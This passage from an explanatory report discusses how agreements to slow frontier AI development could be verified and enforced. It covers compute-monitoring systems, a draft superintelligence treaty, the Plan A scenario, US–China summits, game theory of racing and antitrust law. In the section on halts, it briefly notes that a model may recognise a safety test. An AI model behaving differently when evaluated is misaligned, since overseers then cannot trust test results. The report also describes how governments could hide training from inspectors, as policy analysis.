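The same method could help with a limit on pretraining loss. Inspectors could measure a saved model's loss on a secret common text without taking the model away.

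The difficulty is that the inspecting country must trust the computer that repeats the work, while the owner must trust that computer not to leak anything. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to do this. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. The system would work like this:

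1. Simple devices on the network cables record what goes in and out of the owner's servers. They send the inspecting country only fingerprints, and the owner keeps the records.
2. The inspecting country later picks some of the fingerprints at random.
3. The owner puts the matching records into a sealed group of computers with no outside connection, which repeats the work.
4. These computers release only an answer in a form that both sides have agreed on, such as whether the work was training.

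Processors from different suppliers would check each other's results, and guards and sensors would watch for tampering. Cankaya wants to add the system to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

The system would not need to catch every violation, because a government trying to cheat in secret fails if inspectors catch it once. If the sealed computers rerun one job in 1,000, a government that runs 3,000 forbidden jobs has a 95% chance of getting caught.

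But a mismatch does not prove cheating, because a software bug or a cosmic ray that changed one bit of memory could also cause it. A cheat could blame a malfunction, and a government that treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya points to the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning, and wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate.

The system would protect models much better than ideas, because models contain far more data. If a spy could get one kilobit a second out of the sealed computers, stealing a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years, but stealing a one-page description of a better training method would take less than half a minute.

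Cankaya's paper is a working draft in which Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes, and some parts of the proposal are far from ready. One proposed safeguard is to wipe a rack's memory regularly, so that nobody can keep a partly trained model there. In a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, the wipe took about 24 hours and missed more than 100 terabytes.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

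*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would rely on checks like these. The treaty would stop capability progress until developers could build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, think this might take decades.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
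| A run above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| A run below 10^22 operations | Allowed freely |

These limits are very low. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, took four to five times as much computing as the treaty would allow. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another one on that scale. The separate limit on further training matters because it covers reinforcement learning, which a limit on pretraining loss would miss.

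Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40% use, 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10^24 operations but only 18 days to reach 10^22. The rule would therefore protect the ban on large training runs well, but people could still run many smaller ones without the required approval.

Scher and colleagues propose tracing existing chips as well as new ones. The danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so existing chips matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them. Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, intelligence, inspections and tips from insiders.

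The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or would make the treaty harder to verify. Its drafters dislike this ban but consider it necessary, because better methods would otherwise make up for the limits on computing power. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview many of them. An unfamiliar method found by inspectors in an approved training run would be evidence of banned research.

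The United States and China would run the treaty through a council that decides by consensus and approves challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites. The draft appears to let either country block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council's members vote against it.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the ban, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work, but they don't specify a test for these safety milestones. They also acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and propose reaching the treaty in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building.

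### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes how the two countries could slow AI development without stopping it. It is a scenario in which the American government follows the project's advice, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Capability progress | Stops, possibly for decades | Continues under a ceiling that both countries raise together |
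| Training of new frontier models | Banned | Allowed at sites that both countries inspect |
| Research | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence | Allowed if developers publish it |
| If a country breaks the agreement | Sanctions first, then stronger measures to disrupt its work | Either country can destroy the data centres built under the agreement |

The plan would separate data centres that serve customers from those that do research. At the sites serving customers, conversations would remain private, and slow connections would make training very inefficient. Inspectors from several countries would make sure that companies published everything from the research sites. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Lawfare in August that this would let outside scientists spot dangerous work and make it harder for a regulator to treat companies unequally.

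New data centres would have kill switches that either government could use. Otherwise, if the agreement collapsed, the chips built up while it was in force would make the race even faster. If the governments don't trust the switches, Kokotajlo suggests putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them.

The project expects the two countries to locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan. He adds that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. The other 1.5% could still be a lot of chips. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s. By the earlier arithmetic, it could do 10^26 operations in about six days if it could connect them all.

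Plan A argues that a secret project would have very few chips compared with the world total of about 200 million, and would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. However, *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain. Published research would also give a secret project many of the same improvements, which the plan tries to limit by relying more on larger training runs than on better methods.

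Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to calling such an agreement "trustless" because each government would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Friedman adds that monitoring can show whether a state broke a rule but gives it no reason to stay in the agreement when its interests change. Both points are fair, but checks can be useful without removing the need for trust, since a government that would never accept its rival's word might accept a small risk of undetected cheating.

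*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a more practical problem. The plan explains how to make computing visible but not how the governments would decide what to allow. If inspectors see a new training method and the two countries disagree about whether it is safe, someone has to decide. A treaty with numerical limits avoids some of these arguments, but only while the numbers remain sensible.

Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before a deal with China. He thinks strong domestic rules would make such a deal more likely. After the Hugging Face incident, he raised his estimate of the chance of something like Plan A from 15% to 18%.

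### What hardware checks miss

Better algorithms are the biggest long-term problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the 29,000-chip run would soon become much easier to hide:

| Years from now | Chips needed to train an equally capable model in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 |
| 2 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 360 |
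| 6 | 40 |
| 7 | 13 |

After seven years, the chips would fit under the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored clusters. If AI doubled the pace of progress, that would take three and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold on its own. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but would eventually have to monitor home computers.

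Reinforcement learning is hard to detect because much of it involves a model attempting tasks, which looks like serving customers. Many sites can produce the attempts and send only the text to a smaller cluster that updates the model. A cheating government could hide that cluster and send the tasks to its monitored data centres as ordinary requests. Inspectors who measured only traffic volume would probably notice nothing. If they could examine a random sample of requests, they might recognise the tasks, but they would still have to find out where the answers went.

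Limits on research by AI agents are even harder to verify. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the most difficult violation to detect, and Northgate's condition forbids exactly that. Re-running the work can confirm which model wrote a piece of code, but someone still has to judge whether the code would help train a more capable model or is part of, say, an accounting program. Interviews would also become less useful, because a few people supervising agents could do work that once took hundreds of researchers, any of whom might have revealed a violation.

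Hardware checks are therefore better suited to limits on the size of training runs, or on pretraining loss, than to limits on recursive self-improvement.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Scher and colleagues model much of their draft treaty on nuclear agreements. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency negotiated the details of inspections with each country separately. Scher and colleagues note that such precedents show that governments can agree to these measures, not that the measures would work for AI.

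The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for materials. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and a frontier model needs advanced chips, and few organisations can make any of these. But the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold every year, with no similar fall in the uranium needed for a bomb. Highly enriched uranium also has few civilian uses, whereas the same chips can switch between answering customers' questions and training a model within a day. And a country can run a stolen model straight away, but it would still have to build a bomb from a stolen design.

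The two kinds of agreement can also tolerate different amounts of failure. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons, yet people generally credit the nuclear treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could be disastrous, so their treaty would have to stop every attempt to build one. People who expect less danger from one violation could accept a weaker agreement, especially if it bought time for safety work.

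Slow negotiation is another problem. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years to negotiate. At the threefold annual rate, the computing needed for a given model would fall almost 20,000-fold in that time. Nuclear agreements can also break down. Alexander points out that New START, a later treaty between Russia and America, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He concludes that an AI agreement should aim to finish its work within a decade or two.

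### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the Americans sent mainly technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against repeating this mismatch. Talks about verification would need both kinds of people, since engineers would have to explain what monitoring could reveal and officials would have to decide whether to allow it.

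In 2026 the two presidents met three times:

| Meeting | What they agreed | Form of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold talks on AI between the two governments | Official announcement |
| Washington, September | To set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications | Official announcements by both governments |
| Shenzhen, November | To establish "minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump's spoken account, without details |
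| Shenzhen, November | To keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Spoken account by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

China announced the May agreement as a plan for dialogue (Lia Zhu, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, 2026). At the September summit, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups.

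The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, although it doesn't limit training. A verification system would need something like it. With the channel already in place, the two governments could ask each other about a strange monitor reading before either accused the other of cheating.

The November commitments are less definite. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

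Even a written version of the military promise would be hard to check. The Oxford report predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, because inspectors would have to examine the equipment that armies most want to hide. A limit on large training runs would be easier to verify, but neither government has said the two discussed one.

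Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence, but that Chinese companies were ordering few while they tried to develop their own. That makes verification harder, because American sales records don't include the chips China makes for itself. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the future of their tariff truce.

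## Can the conditions hold under competition, and are they the right policy?

A promise to slow down can hold between rivals if each would probably catch the other cheating and if cheating would do the cheater more harm than good. In the United States, however, such a promise may be illegal unless the government approves or requires it. Whether slowing down is wise is a separate dispute, and much of it depends on facts that nobody has established, such as how fast AI will improve and how much Chinese developers rely on American models.

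### A game between two developers

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why companies that would all prefer to slow down might still race.

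Suppose Northgate and its rival Eastmoor each decide every year whether to slow down or race. The table gives their yearly profits in invented units, after allowing for the risk of an accident:

| | Eastmoor slows down | Eastmoor races |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate slows down | 20 each | Northgate 5, Eastmoor 30 |
| Northgate races | Northgate 30, Eastmoor 5 | 10 each |

Northgate and Eastmoor both earn more if both slow down than if both race. But each earns more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and earn 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios describes the AI race.

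A penalty can change the result. If Eastmoor keeps its promise, Northgate gains 10 by cheating, so the promise is stable only if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

With a penalty of 50, detection must be likelier than one in five, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. The answer changes a lot with the size of the gain:

| Penalty | Detection needed if cheating gains 10 | Detection needed if cheating gains 40 |
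|---|---|---|
| 20 | Above 50% | Even certain detection is not enough |
| 50 | Above 20% | Above 80% |
| 100 | Above 10% | Above 40% |
| 200 | Above 5% | Above 20% |

The gain from cheating probably rises as AI does more of the research, because a secret head start then grows faster. A penalty that deters cheating this year could therefore be too small in two years.

Today's fines are too small. Suppose a company with $50 billion in revenue could gain $1 billion by breaking a promise. The EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion would deter it only if the chance of detection were above two in three. California's $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

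Where no court can impose a fine, the usual penalty for cheating is the end of cooperation. If Eastmoor catches Northgate cheating and both race from then on, Northgate earns 10 a year instead of 20, so it loses 50 over five years. But the prospect of this loss won't deter a company that expects to win the race within a year.

### What the simple game leaves out

The formula assumes that somebody can still punish the cheater. If the first company to automate its research gains a lead that nobody can close, or a model powerful enough to protect it from regulators, catching it afterwards achieves little, so the outcome depends on how soon the others find out.

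Verification must also avoid wrongly accusing honest companies. With a penalty of 50, an honest company that is wrongly accused 5% of the time loses 2.5 a year on average, and the chance of catching a cheater must exceed 25% instead of 20% to deter cheating. If the company is wrongly accused more than 20% of the time, it loses more than the 10 it gains from the agreement and would do better not to sign.

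The simple game also treats the danger as fixed. In a second paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety work advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. In the simplest version this risk is constant, and two levels of it matter:

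- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a slowdown
- above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer stable, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does

Here g is the speed of safety work as a share of the top speed of development, α is how fast a company's profits grow with its own capability, and β is how fast they shrink with its rival's. With α = 2 and β = 1, the levels are 0.5 and 1.0 if safety work moves at half of top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it moves at 90%. Faster safety work therefore makes a slowdown easier to sustain, because companies that wait for it give up less growth.

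When the risk is between the two levels, both racing and slowing down are stable, and each company's choice depends on what it expects of the other. An agreement can do the most good here because it can change those expectations. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, that the situation is now so dangerous that it isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and that a company should stop alone because this makes it easier for others to stop. In the economists' terms, he thinks the risk is above the upper level. But the firms in the economists' model know how large the risk is, while real companies disagree about it.

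Secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain. If companies see each other's models only on release, a cheater can build a lead before anyone responds. With the same α and β, safety work at half of top speed and a discount rate of 3, companies can sustain the slowdown with a response delay about seven times as long at a risk of 0.9 as at 0.6. An embedded evaluator who reports on internal models would shorten the delay, which is probably the best commercial reason for a company to accept one.

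Faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that would each like to stop second, because neither knows whether its rival would ever stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can make things worse at first, because each company loses little by waiting for the other to stop, so both wait. Stopping becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes in his newsletter *Import AI 468* that a slowdown needs both open information and ways to verify it.

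### When rivals agree, they may break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could put a joint pause in that category, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop and sell better products.

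Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might treat AI more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

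The legal risk rises with the features that would make a promise hold:

| Design | Would it hold? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself when to pause | Poorly, because continuing carries no penalty | Low |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Better | Moderate, because one company's failed test can stop another's work |
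| The companies sign a pact with checks and penalties | Best | High |

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed the first big lawsuit six days after Amodei's September essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. They say a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

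The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one, and that Lehane confirmed the next day that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that these statements show the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

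Anyone bringing an antitrust case would still have to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court has said that rivals do not break the law merely by watching and following one another, and Amodei's essay proposed no figure that the others could have accepted. The weeks of joint work may be better evidence of an agreement, depending on what the companies discussed.

### How the government could make it lawful

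| Government action | What it would do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission | Say how the agencies would judge safety agreements | States and private plaintiffs could still sue |
| An agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Give companies a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under an approved plan | The government would have to approve the plan and supervise it |
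| A narrow exemption passed by Congress | Protect specified safety talks or pauses | Companies might use it as cover for ordinary collusion |
| A law that makes every developer stop at a set threshold | Replace the agreement with a legal duty | Congress would have to choose the threshold |

Guidance is the quickest of these. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which the American Action Forum says left companies uncertain. The agencies have since asked for comments on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, asked the agencies to protect joint work on AI safety and security. The Justice Department's antitrust chief has said he is open to "creative solutions" but must still crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

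The policy analyst Samuel Hammond prefers a section 708 agreement, under which an industry group would share safety practices, pay for outside testing and enforce coordinated delays. Such an agreement could be ready sooner than a new law. Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with anyone. A law could also impose the penalties the game requires. The White House Accord has no legal force, so it neither protects companies from conspiracy claims nor imposes penalties.

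### The case for conditions now

Amodei, Altman and Brockman all want conditions on frontier development, and Hammond wants them in place before AI can run the whole research process. Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the gaps between models give people time to test and adapt, and that these gaps could nearly disappear once AI does all the research. No law explicitly stops a company from letting this happen.

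A well-placed limit also does little harm if these fears are exaggerated, because models will take longer to reach it. The harder problem for its supporters is that a misplaced limit could delay new medicines and economic growth for no benefit.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tries to reduce that cost. It proposes first identifying which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. Capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today. The institute also wants early policies to target only serious and irreversible harms and to be worthwhile even if the risks prove small. These policies should be hard to misuse and should avoid slowing the spread of existing AI or penalising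 careful companies and countries.

These are good tests for a first law, but the plan is not yet a full condition because it gives no threshold and no milestone for resuming the risky work. The word "encourage" may also be too weak for a company that expects to win by continuing. The institute's warning about delay is more convincing. If politicians wait for a frightening accident, they may choose a blunt measure such as a ban on new data centres, which would also block harmless uses of AI.

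### The case for a halt

In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they pause AI development. He argued that they had lost control of their models and had promised to stop if this happened. He quoted a 2025 promise from OpenAI, another from Meta that year, and a 2023 pledge that Anthropic had dropped six months before his letter.

That supports his side quite well. A company can redefine a milestone, choose an easy test or rewrite its policy, and a model may recognise the test. A halt is harder to evade in these ways, and an inspector can check it without judging how much safety is enough. Irving and the drafters of the treaty against superintelligence also think the danger is too great for development to continue.

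But supporters of a halt have to say what would end it. If proof of safety would, they need the same milestones as everyone else. If they have no answer, they are asking for a permanent ban, which is a different policy and much harder to keep in force. They also need other developers to stop, unless Irving is right that stopping alone is worthwhile. In August, Mowshowitz, who takes the danger as seriously as most, did not think a full pause was warranted, but said this could quickly change.

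### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Fudenberg and Koh name the investors Marc Andreessen and Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who argue that if one side slows down, its rival will press ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes this argument about China, and Anthropic made it about less careful companies when it dropped its pledge. The argument is serious because a slowdown could change who builds the most dangerous models without delaying them much.

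One reply is to make the promise depend on what rivals do. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests a speed limit with an exception if a company would fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". "Demonstrably" matters because most companies probably think they are more careful than their rivals, so an outsider should decide when the exception applies.

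The other reply is that slowing American companies would also slow the companies that copy them. A developer can copy a stronger model by training its own on that model's answers, which is called distillation, or by stealing it. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from distillation and American methods.

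These figures imply that without new American models to copy, China would advance at between a third and two thirds of America's normal speed. At the midpoint, a six-month American halt would reduce a six-month lead to three months. The United States could use some of its lead for safety work and then speed up again.

Planning around these numbers would be risky, because they come from a group that favours pacing and Chinese developers could keep copying the models already on sale. Copying also helps a follower catch up with the leader more than overtake it, so once China caught up, its speed would depend on its own researchers and chips. One test of the estimate is whether Chinese models take longer to match American models that companies have kept off the market.

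The risk of theft is a better reason to doubt that racing protects the lead. The project says American companies are far from able to keep out state hackers, so a faster American company might just give China a better model to steal. Slowing down while improving security could leave America with a larger lead later.

The Institute for Progress wants to extend the American lead to gain time, by tightening controls on chips, preventing distillation and protecting models against theft. A reader of a shorter version of the proposal, by the institute's researchers Fist and Khan, objected that extending the lead would seem to mean more of the risky research that pacing is supposed to reduce. That is true if America extends its lead by developing AI faster, but better security would extend it without any new capabilities.

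### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

Fudenberg and Koh write that critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Those companies can afford lawyers and auditors, and some are asking for the rules. If they all slow down, they can also keep charging for products that improve less.

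Applying the rules only to the largest developers, as the state laws mostly do, spares start-ups much of the burden. The effect on competition among the large developers depends on the kind of limit. Suppose Northgate's model completes 64% of the research tasks and Eastmoor's completes 50%. A fixed limit of 64% would stop Northgate while Eastmoor caught up. If a rate limit allowed both to gain at most ten points every six months, Eastmoor could stay 14 points behind until Northgate had almost completed the test. A rate limit should therefore apply only to models near the frontier.

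Even a fixed limit could protect the leaders if they helped write the tests or choose the auditors. Competitors and independent researchers should have a say in both.

### Do officials know enough?

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026) that officials could not yet design good safety standards and would probably make safety worse by trying. He preferred that companies write their own plans and private auditors check that the companies follow them. He compared this to financial auditing, which he estimated costs public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. He also warned that audits could burden new companies, become a box-ticking exercise, or fall under the industry's influence.

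His doubts are reasonable, since even METR cannot measure acceleration precisely, but they are a stronger argument against detailed technical rules than against conditions in general. A law could require each developer to state its own limit and milestone, and let an outsider stop work until the developer meets the milestone. Officials would not need to know the right number in advance, though someone would still have to reject limits that were far too loose.

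Ball later signed the July statement on pacing. He said the slowdown he had in mind was temporary and that progress would still be much faster than in 2026.

### Does a pause store up a later jump?

Suppose Northgate stops training for two years but keeps buying chips, doubling its stock each year. Its researchers also find methods that make training three times as efficient each year. When the pause ends, Northgate has four times the chips and can use them nine times as efficiently, so its next training run could have 36 times the effective compute of its last.

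Without the pause, Northgate would have made the same 36-fold gain over the two years, but through a series of models that people could test one at a time. The pause therefore removes the models in between without changing how powerful the final model is or when it arrives. That avoids two years of risk from those models, but people lose the chance to learn from each one before a stronger one arrives.

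The jump would be smaller if Northgate bought fewer chips during the pause, or if its researchers found fewer improvements because they could not run large experiments. But Northgate might keep buying chips to serve customers, and AI agents could go on searching for better methods unless the pause covered research too.

The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" and worries about it more under a long international agreement than a short domestic slowdown. Ending a pause in steps would help only while the agreement held, so a long agreement also needs a plan for the chips in case it breaks down, such as the kill switches in the project's Plan A.

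### Facts and values

Mowshowitz thinks most sincere disagreements about AI policy come from different expectations about how fast AI will advance and what it will be able to do. One way to check is to ask two opponents what policy they would support if they shared a forecast. If they would support the same one, their disagreement is about facts.

| Question | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|
| How much will AI speed up its own development? | Fact |
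| How much does China's progress depend on American models? | Fact |
| How large a jump would follow a pause? | Fact |
| How much danger is worth accepting for earlier benefits? | Value |
| How much should people alive today count compared with later generations? | Value |
| Who should have the power to stop development? | Both: who would use it well is a fact, and who has the right to it is a value |

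People can sometimes agree on a policy while disagreeing about the facts. Fist and Khan suggest that clear thresholds could help, since someone who thinks a dangerous level of automation is impossible loses nothing by accepting a limit at that level. Experts at a 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagreed about how likely extreme acceleration was, but the workshop's report concluded that the possibility justified preparing for it.

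The July statement also appealed to people with very different views of the risk. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who saw roughly a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, signed it, and so did Ball, who expects AI to go extraordinarily well with even moderate care.

Thresholds cannot settle a disagreement about values. Suppose everyone agreed that delaying AI by a year would cut the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, but that faster AI would save 30 million people who would otherwise die that year. With about eight billion people alive, the lower extinction risk would prevent 16 million deaths on average. Someone who counted only people alive today would reject the delay, while someone who also cared about the billions who might live later could reasonably accept it.
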